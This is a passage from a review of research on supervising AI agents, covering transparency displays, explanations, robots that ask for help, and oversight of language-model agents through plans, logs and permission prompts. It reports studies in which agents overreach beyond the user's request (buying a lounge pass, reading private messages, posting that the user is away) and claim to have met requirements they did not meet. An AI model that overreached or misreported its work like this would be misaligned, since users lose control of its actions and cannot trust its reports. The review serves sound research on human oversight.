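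The displays followed the *situation awareness-based agent transparency model*, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. *Agent transparency* here means how far a display lets a person grasp what an agent intends, why, and with what likely result. The model has three levels, based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness:

1. The agent's current state, its goal and the plan it proposes.
2. Its reasons, including the constraints and trade-offs it considered.
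3. What it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these projections are.

The three levels here describe what is on the operator's screen, whereas Endsley's describe what a person has understood. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may not need all three, only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

Each display in the experiment included everything in the one before it. The third added uncertainty but no projected outcome. The acceptance rates come from Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department:

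| Display | What it added | Correct recommendations that operators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | A basic plan, such as a friendly boat searching sector A1 | 76% |
| Plan and reasons | How speed, coverage, vehicle capabilities and the environment affected the recommendation | 87% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | What the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect speed | 89% |

Nearly all of the improvement in this measure came from the reasons, and the last two figures did not differ significantly. Response times and workload did not increase with transparency. The researchers measured workload both objectively and with questionnaires.

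The acceptance rates alone don't rule out overreliance. Suppose the fullest display had only made people 13 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation. They would have gained 0.65 of a mission per block on the five correct recommendations and lost 0.39 on the three wrong ones, so their total would have risen slightly even though they were no better at telling good plans from bad.

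Mercado and colleagues report that performance increased with the level of transparency. If it rose again when the display also showed uncertainty, most of that gain must have come from more rejections of wrong plans, since correct acceptances hardly changed. That would make the uncertainty display more valuable than it appears from the table.

### Why reasons helped these operators

The operators might know something relevant that the agent had left out, so they could check its reasons against what they knew. In the beer-review experiment of Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, the person and the AI read the same text, so an explanation mostly pointed the person to words she could already see. Suppose the agent recommends a plan because it uses the fastest boat, but the operator has just read that the commander cares more about covering the whole area. Once she sees that the agent chose the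 plan for its speed, she can reject it. With only the plan on her screen, she would have to work out the merits of both plans herself. The agent also made frequent mistakes, which left plenty of room for improvement.

### When more information made decisions worse

Bhaskara found only five experiments that had compared levels of transparency in this way. In general, people performed better when they saw the agent's reasons. Adding more on top of the reasons had mixed effects. The other four experiments were:

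| Task | What the displays added to the agent's reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles | Projected success, then uncertainty | Correct acceptance was highest with everything on the screen, but the researchers reported no significance test |
| Accepting or rejecting new routes for a convoy | The age of the report behind the recommendation | Performance got worse |
| Choosing routes for a team of simulated soldiers | The predicted effect of each route on resources | Performance got worse |
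| Monitoring a robot that accompanies a squad | Predicted outcomes, then uncertainty | Situation awareness improved with predicted outcomes, but not once uncertainty was added |

In the convoy experiment, the simplest message recommended a change of route, the next added that there was dense fog in the area, and the fullest also said how long ago this was reported. In *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army report on shared decision-making, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) conclude that short explanations reduced misuse of the agent, while superfluous information hurt performance.

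An operator who learns that a fog warning is an hour old has a new reason to doubt it, but she can't tell from its age whether the fog has cleared. The researchers thought that the extra detail had created ambiguity. Operators also had little time to think it over, because they were watching for threats and answering messages from headquarters.

The experiments also disagree on other measures. Stowers and colleagues (2016) report in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* that people used a vehicle-management display more effectively as it revealed more, but found it less usable when it showed uncertainty. Mercado's operators found the fuller displays more usable. In an earlier experiment with a supervised robot, *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), transparency helped people trust the robot appropriately but did not improve their situation awareness. Situation awareness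 did improve in the later experiment with the squad robot.

Some of this disagreement may arise because the experiments used the word "level" differently. The highest level meant uncertainty in one experiment, predicted fuel or energy use in another and the age of a report in a third. The findings support showing brief reasons that the operator can check, but not a general rule that displays with more levels are better.

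### Why a crew should benefit from explanations

People who share work with agents have to decide who does what, as well as whether an agent is right. In their paper on the block-finding game, Harbers and colleagues give two arguments for why explanations should help. Someone who knows an agent's plans can fit her own actions around them. She may also trust an agent more if she knows its reasons, and trust affects whether she uses what it tells her. For example, a message that the agent will deliver the red block saves time only if she believes it and looks for a different block.

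The players felt better informed but finished no faster. A crew can show no benefit for three reasons. The information may not affect any decision a crew member has to make. She may need it but lack the time, skill or authority to act on it. Or the crew may have improved too little for the experiment to detect.

The ratings in the block game support the first reason. The explanations stated the agent's goals, but players rated their understanding of why it acted as it did at 5.9 out of 7 with explanations and 5.7 without, a difference that could easily be chance. They evidently felt they already understood this. Only their sense of what the agent was doing at the moment clearly improved. Finishing times also varied so much that a small gain could have gone undetected.

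Players still preferred the explanations. Fifteen of the 16 said the explaining agent gave the right amount of information, while ten said the other agent gave too little. Harbers and colleagues also report that players who rated performance highly tended to have done worse, with correlations of about −0.5. They may have misread this result. If they correlated ratings with finishing times, a negative correlation means that higher-rated pairs were faster, and they don't mention reversing the times first.

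### Explaining requests to swap tasks

The block game left little room for specialisation because either player could fetch any block. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave* (Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2022) used tasks in which crew members had very different skills and could ask each other to take over a job. If an agent refuses such a request without explaining why, its partner can't tell whether it lacks the skill, is too busy or is too far away.

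The researchers first tested how much swapping tasks helped, using crews of five software agents that repaired damage on a simulated ship. Each crew made 100 runs in an easy scenario and 100 in a difficult one. Crews that used accurate knowledge of each other's skills finished 46% sooner in the easy scenario and 43% sooner in the difficult one than crews that never swapped. Crews that also considered distance and workload finished only 42% and 34% sooner, possibly because the researchers had chosen poor limits for refusing a request. The test shows that knowing whom to ask can save a lot of time, but not how much a crew loses when its members' beliefs are wrong, because all of these agents had perfect knowledge of each other.

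Forty-four people then took part in the main experiment, but technical problems left only 36 for the analysis. Each person worked with two agents on the ship and with two others in a simulated search for earthquake victims in damaged buildings. In the building task, only the person could treat victims and only the agents could clear rubble. Each participant's agents gave explanations in one task but not in the other. After four increasingly complicated scenarios of each task, participants answered questions about the agents.

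| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Score for predicting when agents would request, accept or refuse a job (maximum 1) | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Valid reasons for requests and replies, per person | 7.67 | 4.67 |
| Mentions of workload among those reasons, per person | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Knowing which crew member was best for a job | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
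| Knowing which job was best for a crew member | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

The improvement in prediction had a p-value of 0.03, which is not strong evidence when prediction is one of three scores for understanding. But people also gave more good reasons in their written answers after working with agents that explained themselves.

Schadd and colleagues conclude that better mental models did not lead to better team performance, but the performance results they report are questionnaire answers. The agents' explanations did not make collaboration feel more fluent. Their effect on mental effort is unclear, because the researchers report no significant difference in the text but p = 0.012 in the results table. Average effort was slightly lower with explanations. The researchers logged what happened during the tasks but report no finishing times or numbers of victims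 rescued, so it is unclear whether the crews did better.

There is still good reason to expect no large gain. The all-agent crews saved most of their time by giving each job to a skilled member, and the explanations did not measurably improve people's knowledge of who was skilled at what. The explanations did improve people's ability to predict the reply to a request, which can save them a wasted message but won't help them notice that they are sending a repair to the wrong partner. The extra attention people paid to workload might not have helped much either, because the all-agent crews finished later when they took workload and distance into account.

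People here most needed to know each agent's skills, much as workers on the assembly line needed to know the error boundary. The agents were always visible on the screen, so participants could learn something about their skills by watching, which may be why the explanations added so little.

### Choosing explanations to suit a team leader

A person leading a rescue may want different explanations from someone who works alongside the robot. *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (Kap, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested explanations chosen for a leader. People in a preliminary study ranked several types of explanation for six situations that might arise in a search. In the main experiment, 46 participants led a simulated search and rescue with a robot. The robot gave one group the types of explanation ranked best for a leader and gave the other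 group types chosen at random.

Participants who received the chosen types of explanation trusted the robot more, found it easier to understand, were more satisfied with the explanations and felt it was more aware of them as users. Their team performance and situation awareness were not significantly better.

The higher ratings are unsurprising, because Kap had selected the explanations by asking people which ones they preferred. The ratings also don't show that anyone understood the robot better. Participants showed no clear gain on the situation-awareness test, which measured their knowledge more directly. Since they weren't shown to know more, the lack of improvement in rescue results may not need a special explanation.

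With about 23 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Both groups received explanations, so it compared two ways of choosing them and could not show whether giving explanations is better than giving none.

In *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024), participants rated an AI teammate as more trustworthy and more competent when it explained less. They worked with the AI to set up a simulated computer network, switching on the devices and connecting the cables while the AI configured the software.

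This division of work may explain the result. Someone connecting cables has little use for a detailed account of how her teammate configured a device, even though both jobs contribute to the same network. In follow-up design sessions with 12 of the participants, what people wanted explained, and when, depended on what the team needed to know.

### Taking decisions back from a firefighting robot

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) found that explanations did change people's behavior. Seventy-two people supervised a simulated firefighting robot in a burning building with 14 offices. The robot faced decisions such as whether to put out a fire before evacuating a mildly injured victim, or whether to send firefighters into danger to rescue someone critically injured.

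The robot estimated how morally sensitive each decision was. It made the less sensitive decisions itself and passed the more sensitive ones to the person, who could also take over decisions the robot had assigned to itself. The researchers based the estimates on advice from the Rotterdam Fire Brigade and a survey in which 54 people rated the sensitivity of different situations.

Everyone worked with a more autonomous robot, which kept more decisions for itself, and a less autonomous one. The researchers also divided participants into three groups according to what the robot told them when it assigned a decision:

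- It gave no additional information.
- It showed how much each feature of the situation, such as the temperature or the number of victims, had contributed to its estimate.
- It described the potential consequences of the decision.

People disagreed with the robot more often and took back more decisions when it described potential consequences. The effect was stronger for more sensitive decisions. They also trusted the less autonomous robot more on moral matters, agreed with it more and had more meaningful control over it. Meaningful control here means being able to influence the robot's behaviour and take responsibility for the results.

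The consequences bore directly on the participant's choice of whether to make the decision herself. Knowing that a firefighter might be hurt helps her judge whether she is willing to leave the decision to a machine, whereas knowing that the temperature had raised the robot's estimate helps her understand the estimate. She could also act on that judgement by pressing a button. None of the three reasons for a missing effect applied to her behaviour.

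It is harder to tell whether the extra overrides were good ones. Vivid consequences could make people suspicious of every decision, and in the earlier worked example, an explanation that only raised suspicion lowered the team's total. People took back sensitive decisions in particular, so they were probably being somewhat selective, but a frightening description may just influence people more when lives are at stake. The researchers set out to measure trust, agreement and control, and did not use the number of victims saved to evaluate the explanations.

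That number would not have settled the question anyway. An override may delay a rescue that the robot would have handled equally well, but a fire service may still want a person to decide whether firefighters risk their lives. To calculate the team's expected utility, someone has to say how many minutes of delay having a person make that decision is worth.

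## Agents that ask for help instead of explaining themselves

An explanation of an agent's policy is meant to teach a person when to step in. In the takeover model of Menkes and colleagues, the person has to find the right moment herself. An agent that asks for help helps her find it by alerting her directly, as a coding agent does when it asks permission to run a command.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to decide when to ask for help. Twenty people then supervised a real robot. When it used the learned alerts to ask for help, it explored more ground and people reported a lower workload than when it used simpler alerts or none. The study did not compare the alerts with an explanation of the robot's policy.

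### How the robot learns when to ask

The robot explores places such as tunnels, where it can get stuck at a dead end or go back and forth over the same ground. A supervisor helps by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. At each step, the alert policy either lets the robot carry on or asks for help. It bases this decision on the recent history of the robot's speed, movement, explored area and alerts, and on maps of nearby obstacles.

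Jiang and colleagues used *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from recordings instead of new trials. The recordings came from 134 missions in a simulator. From them, the program learned one action-value for asking and another for carrying on, based on these rewards:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot explores new ground in a step | +1 |
| The robot explores nothing new in a step | −1 |
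| It asks, the person helps, and it explores more ground | between 6 and 11 |
| It asks, the person helps, and it makes no progress | −1 |
| It asks, nobody helps, and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
| It asks, nobody helps, and it stays stuck | +1 |

The reward for a successful request is 1 + 10/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the increase in explored area after the person helps. Because Δ includes any progress the robot would have made alone, a robot that was about to free itself could earn a high reward for asking.

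The program also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person helps. These predictions affect the choice of action only indirectly. They share part of the neural network with the action-values, so learning them encourages the network to represent information useful for deciding when to ask.

### What the robot knows about its supervisor

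The robot is not told whether its supervisor is a novice or an expert, so it can only infer how useful the supervisor's help will be from the situation and from what happened after earlier interventions. Jiang and colleagues leave more explicit models of individual users to future work.

To cover different skill levels in the training data, the researchers built two simulated users, a novice and an expert, from the behaviour of 27 people in an earlier experiment. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices in that experiment intervened early, while more experienced people waited until the robot met an obstacle. Experts guided the robot away from trouble, but novices often placed waypoints badly and sent it on needless detours.

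In the experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues, even people familiar with controlling robots chose a better action than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of their corrections. A robot that asks for help whenever it has trouble will therefore sometimes get help that makes things worse.

### Results with simulated users

Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy with three other ways of deciding when to ask:

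- The threshold rule asked if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.
- The score rule used the two predictions directly. It asked when predicted progress alone was below 0.2 and the predicted benefit of help was above 0.2, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
- A *contextual bandit* called LinUCB estimated the immediate reward of each choice, added a bonus for uncertainty, and picked the higher total. It did not consider how asking now would affect later rewards.

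They ran 50 simulated missions with novice-like users and 50 with expert-like ones. All the users responded to alerts immediately.

| | Area explored, novice users | Area explored, expert users | Recovery time after an alert, novice users | Recovery time after an alert, expert users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 190 m² | 199 m² | 101 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Score rule | 205 m² | 219 m² | 64 seconds | 44 seconds |
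| Bandit | 206 m² | 224 m² | 57 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Learned policy | 217 m² | 232 m² | 41 seconds | 29 seconds |

The learned policy explored 14% to 17% more ground than the threshold rule, but only 3% to 5% more than the bandit. Without the two extra predictions, it explored less than the bandit with both kinds of user. With novice users, adding back only the prediction of the robot's own progress recovered nearly all of the loss, raising the area explored from 199 to 216 m². For these users, that prediction apparently contributed more than the prediction of the person's help.

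The researchers also estimated the benefit of help directly by replaying each of 40 randomly chosen moments twice in the simulator, once with a simulated person intervening and once with the robot continuing alone. The robot explored 7.7 m² more when the simulated person intervened (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0 m²).

This is better evidence than progress after an alert, because it subtracts what the robot would have done anyway. But it measures the value of help only at those 40 moments, so it doesn't show that the alert policy finds the moments when help is most valuable. To test that, the researchers could have compared the value of help at moments when the policy would ask and moments when it would not.

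### Results with a real robot

The 20 participants, most of them novices, supervised a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot outdoors. Each completed three 10-minute sessions in random order, one with no alerts, one with threshold alerts and one with learned alerts. They could place waypoints at any time. Throughout each session they also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch the robot continuously.

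| | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | n/a | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 19% more ground with learned alerts than with none, and 14% more than with threshold alerts. Both differences were statistically significant, as were the reductions in workload. Several participants said that alerts freed them from constantly monitoring the robot. The paper doesn't report how well participants checked the photographs, so the effect on that task is unclear.

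The explored area is stronger evidence than the alerts' success rate. An alert counted as successful if the person helped and the robot made progress before the next alert. Learned alerts were on average about 56 seconds apart, compared with 35 seconds for threshold alerts, so each had more time to succeed.

Trust did not differ significantly between the three sessions, and people rated the two kinds of alert as almost equally useful. By contrast, many of the explanations described earlier raised people's opinion of the agent without improving the team's result.

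The physical study did not include the score rule or the bandit. The simulations suggest that either might have achieved much of the same improvement over the threshold rule.

### Measuring what an intervention is worth

Researchers can replay the same moment in a simulator, but seldom in real work. *Knowing When to Intervene* instead uses a new virtual coin toss at each eligible decision in an agent's run to determine whether to intervene or let the agent continue. The researchers then record how the run ends.

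In an invented example, a customer-service agent edits a customer's order. If it makes a mistake, it notices and proposes a repair. In each of 400 runs, a coin toss decides whether the proposed edit is reviewed before the agent makes it. Half of the unreviewed edits need a repair, and none of the reviewed edits do.

| Proposal | Successful runs when reviewed | Successful runs when not reviewed | Average effect of a review |
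|---|---|---|---|
| First edit | 180 of 200 (90%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | +20 percentage points |
| Repair | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | +40 percentage points |

The first row covers what happens later in the run, including any randomly assigned review of a repair. The comparison is fair because the coin toss, not the difficulty of the request, determined which proposals got a review.

The actual estimates also use a program's predictions to reduce the effect of luck. Suppose the program predicts an 80% chance of success with a review and 70% without, and a reviewed run succeeds. That decision contributes 0.50, which is the predicted difference of 0.10 plus twice the 0.20 prediction error. The error counts double because only half of the decisions get a review. The average over many decisions gives the right effect even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions make it less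 precise.

A supervisor also needs to know which rule to follow throughout a run. *Policy gain* is the average result under a selective intervention rule minus the average result with no interventions at all. To find the team's expected utility, we also have to subtract the cost of the reviews. Suppose a successful run earns 10 points and a review costs 3:

| Rule | Success rate | Policy gain | Reviews per 100 runs | Net points per 100 runs |
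|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never review | 60% | n/a | 0 | 600 |
| Review only repairs | 80% | 20 percentage points | 50 | 650 |
| Review every proposal | 90% | 30 percentage points | 100 | 600 |

Reviewing everything has the largest policy gain, but the reviews take away as much as they add. The policy gain is smaller than the sum of the two separate effects (20 and 40 points) because once someone has reviewed the first edit, no faulty edit is left to repair.

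The longer the run, the less likely coin tosses are to match a particular rule at every decision. With ten decisions, the chance is 1 in 1,024. *Knowing When to Intervene* therefore estimates policy gain with a statistical model of how each intervention affects the final result, and the estimate can be wrong if the model doesn't fit the data.

The researchers checked this on a benchmark of retail customer service, where a stronger language model reviewed the agent's proposals. They used 2,280 randomised runs to estimate the gain from each of nine rules, such as reviewing every request for order details, and all nine estimates were positive. They then ran each rule 456 times. The measured gain was also positive for all nine rules, and for eight it fell within the estimated margin of error.

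The effects varied with what the agent was doing. For an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing requests that only read information had almost no effect on average, but reviewing requests for a customer's account details helped. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers examined many groups without correcting for the number of comparisons. A human reviewer might also catch different mistakes than the language model reviewer did.

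### Testing an explanation in the same way

The same design could test explanations if the coin toss decided whether a supervisor sees one. If the invented example had the same results with "explained" in place of "reviewed", explanations would help twice as much at repairs as at first edits, and researchers could use policy gain to decide whether to display them at every proposal or only at repairs. Researchers should also record each takeover to see whether the explanation improved the supervisor's timing.

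However, people remember explanations. A supervisor who has seen two of them may handle the third decision better even if the coin toss gives her no explanation for it. The design can still measure the effect of one more explanation, but it would underestimate the value of what she learned from the earlier ones. To test a policy summary that people study beforehand, researchers would need to randomise by person. They could then randomise alerts by moment within each session, which would test alerts and explanations separately and together in one experiment.

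### Which failures each one can catch

With alerts, a supervisor doesn't have to remember where the agent fails or watch for those situations, and she can do other work until an alert arrives. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which, after a lesson on an AI's mistakes, only half of the participants could accurately describe where it made them.

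But an alert depends on the agent, or a program monitoring it, detecting that something is wrong. The exploring robot is rewarded for covering new ground, so it is unlikely to ask for help while it is steadily exploring the wrong tunnel. Jiang and colleagues mention other robots that ask when they are uncertain or when they may be about to do something irreversible. Neither approach would help with the unrecognised lorry described earlier, because the car's estimates look normal. A driver who knows that the car misses stationary lorries could still brake in time.

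The first section's example of supervision gives a sense of the trade-off. The agent handles 80 situations well and fails in 20, a well-timed takeover adds 8 points and a needless one subtracts 4. Suppose the supervisor follows every alert, and 4 of the alerts are false alarms:

| What the supervisor has | Failures caught | Needless takeovers | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 16 | 8 | 896 |
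| Alerts that detect 90% of failures | 18 | 4 | 928 |
| Alerts that detect 50% of failures | 10 | 4 | 864 |
| Explanation and alerts that detect 50% of failures | 18 | 12 | 896 |

The alerts help her as much as the explanation does if they detect 70% of the failures. Adding the weaker alerts to the explanation doesn't help, because the false alarms lose as many points as the two additional catches gain. She would do better with both if she also learned from the explanation to dismiss false alarms, and worse if she relied on the alerts and stopped watching for other failures. Jiang and colleagues warn that infrequent requests can reduce a supervisor's situation awareness.

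### Experiments that come close to a comparison

No experiment, at least in robotics and machine learning, appears to have given some people alerts and others an explanation of an acting agent's policy. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works and found that researchers mostly study one intervention at a time, such as explaining, asking for help or changing the timing.

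The closest comparison comes from the 2023 experiment on AI advice, described earlier, in which Mozannar and colleagues taught people an AI's failure patterns. They also tested recommendations, given at the moment of decision, about whether to use the AI's answer, with and without the lessons. When people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, the method improved accuracy by 5.2% over no lessons. On exam questions, where the lessons had not helped, recommendations without lessons made people less accurate. Telling people what to do at the right moment is evidently not always better than teaching them. However, the AI only gave advice and did not act, and the recommendations did more than alert people, because they included a short description of the kind of case.

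Other researchers have studied what a robot should say once it has stopped. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed 70 people a simulated robot that had failed to move an object, and asked them to identify the cause and a solution. People improved most when the robot gave its last successful step and why it had failed, for example that it had finished scanning but could not find the object because something hid it. Saying only that it could not find the object helped less. Each group had about 14 people, and nobody had to notice the failure or carry out the repair.

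*Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people filled a shelf together with a robot and helped resolve its failures. The robot explained each failure and how to resolve it. Success depended on both the type of failure and how much the robot explained. A short alert may be enough when a person can see that an object is out of reach, but they may need to know the reason when the fault is inside the robot.

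## Supervising language-model agents through plans, reasoning and permission prompts

As part of its normal work, a language-model agent can list the steps it plans to take, comment on each one and ask permission before doing something risky. Its supervisor therefore gets a lot of explanation without any special display. In recent experiments, people with this information still trusted flawed plans, accepted wrong answers and approved actions they had never asked for.

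### What the supervisor sees

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a morning flight. She might see any of the following:

| What she sees | Example | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A plan, before the agent starts | Search for morning flights, choose the cheapest, pay | How the agent will carry out each step or react to a surprise |
| Written reasoning, alongside a step | "This flight is the cheapest, so I'll choose it" | Whether the price really determined the choice |
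| A log of steps, during or after the task | Opened the airline's website, selected a flight | Which options the agent never looked at |
| A permission request, before one action | Pay £140 with the saved card? | How the agent got there and what it will do next |

All of these describe a single task. An explanation of a fixed policy, such as the decision tree of the simulated motorway car, also covers what the agent would do in other situations. A language model's policy is usually fixed during a task too, but its state includes everything the model has read, such as the user's wording, files and web pages. The same state rarely recurs, and when it does, the model may still act differently because developers often set it to select words partly at random. Nobody can draw such a policy as a small tree, so the supervisor has to build her mental model of the agent from many separate tasks.

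*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of oversight: plans, explanations, confirmation requests, ways to interrupt the agent or take over, and a preference for actions the user can undo, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message.

### Editing an agent's plan

A supervisor who reviews a plan can correct it before the agent does harm. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in use today. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into one action.

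The researchers divided people into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plans. Another could check each action during execution and correct it or choose a different one. A third could do both, and the last could do neither. Experts had rated the six original plans on a scale of 1 to 5, and three of the plans had flaws.

| Task | Original plan quality | Average quality after editing | Correct results, no involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
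|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Editing improved the plan for only one task, the currency exchange. It made the plan worse for the TV repair and for all three tasks that had started with a perfect plan. Involving users in execution clearly helped with the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, but more than three quarters of the results were still wrong. Across all six tasks, the groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56% and did not differ significantly.

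The currency task shows why a flawed plan can be hard to spot. The user wanted to make two transactions, and the plan mentioned both but put them in the same step. The agent performed only one action per step, so it left out the second transaction. The plan looked complete unless the reader remembered from the tutorial how the agent turned steps into actions, which is part of the agent's policy.

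People without editing tools trusted the flawed plans as often as the good ones. The figures He and colleagues report imply a rate of about 87% for both. Being able to edit a plan did not make this trust more accurate. The researchers suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look right. Editing made the work more mentally demanding and left people less confident in the plans.

However, the measure of trust has a problem, because the researchers asked people whether carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome but scored their answers against the quality of the plan. People who trusted the flawed plan for the credit card bill were usually right about the outcome, since the agent got the right result 78% of the time without help. The plan for the trip to Japan was perfect, but the agent nearly always failed, so a supervisor who judged only the plans would have been wrong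 about the likely outcome of both tasks.

The experiment tested the effect of involvement. It could not show whether seeing a plan helps, because every group saw the plans.

### Looking for mistakes in a log of steps

After an agent finishes, its supervisor can check the result by reading the log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three experiments with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each experiment had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

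In the first experiment, people supervised the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. In another task, someone ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart held only two.

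The second experiment compared ways of summarising a finished run. People accepted wrong answers most often when they saw a flowchart of the agent's actions. They caught 39% of the errors with the flowchart and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two formats were used on different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the errors were to find. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page.

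For the third experiment, the researchers added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | Log with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
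| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The averages and totals imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from no longer rejecting right answers. So the checklist didn't help people catch more errors. It may have helped them catch errors faster, but that difference is within the margin of error. There is slightly stronger, though still weak, evidence that people became more confident when they missed an error.

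Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to this false confidence. They prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a tick. The checklist made the agent's claims easier to read but didn't show whether they were true.

A better display can still help people understand what an agent did. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces VibeTrace, which turns a coding agent's log into an interactive diagram of its steps and how they depend on each other. In a controlled study, people understood the agent's work and diagnosed errors more accurately and quickly with VibeTrace than with conventional logs. Users can also return to an earlier step, correct it and continue from there without restarting the task.

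In a separate benchmark test, reusable instructions that VibeTrace had drawn from earlier runs and people's corrections raised the agent's success rate from 65% to 68%. This result doesn't show that people who see the diagram finish more tasks successfully.

People also have to realise that they should look closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that passed the available checks, or had a defect that made the checks fail. People readily noticed the defects that failed the checks but often missed those that passed, while feeling highly confident. Many checked the code, but only in a general way that could not have revealed the defect.

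A failed check prompts a programmer to investigate, much as stalled progress prompted robot supervisors to take over. Explanations would be most valuable for defects that trigger no failure, because nothing else draws attention to them.

### Writing permission rules in advance

Permission requests alert the supervisor to a decision, but she may stop reading them if they come too often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people could avoid this by writing rules in advance.

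The study had 113 participants, none of whom worked in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. Eleven of the actions were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond the request. For example, the agent offered to buy a $25 lounge pass, to read private messages and to post publicly that the user was travelling.

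There were three conditions:

- People approved or denied every action.
- A language model let eight actions through and asked the person about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- People first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

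| | Approve every action | Model decides what to ask | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate for overreach shown in prompts | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action, with a margin of error of 12 points. It was also 14.5 points lower than in the second condition, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. People in every condition allowed nearly all the necessary actions.

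Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 in a prompt, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

### Why the approval rates don't show the effect of writing rules

The jump to 66.8% may reflect who received prompts rather than any effect of writing rules on how permissive people are. In the first two conditions, everyone received a prompt for all seven overreaching actions, whereas in the third, people received one only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. The third condition's approval rate therefore leaves out people who chose "never", who would probably have refused anyway.

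When the agent asked to read private messages, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action allowed it (35%). Among people who wrote rules, 17 of the 23 who saw the prompt allowed it (74%). The other 12 didn't see the prompt because their rules already covered the request, with ten set to "never" and two to "allow". Across all 35 people who wrote rules, the agent read the messages in 19 cases (54%), so about half of the apparent difference between the groups came from who saw the prompt.

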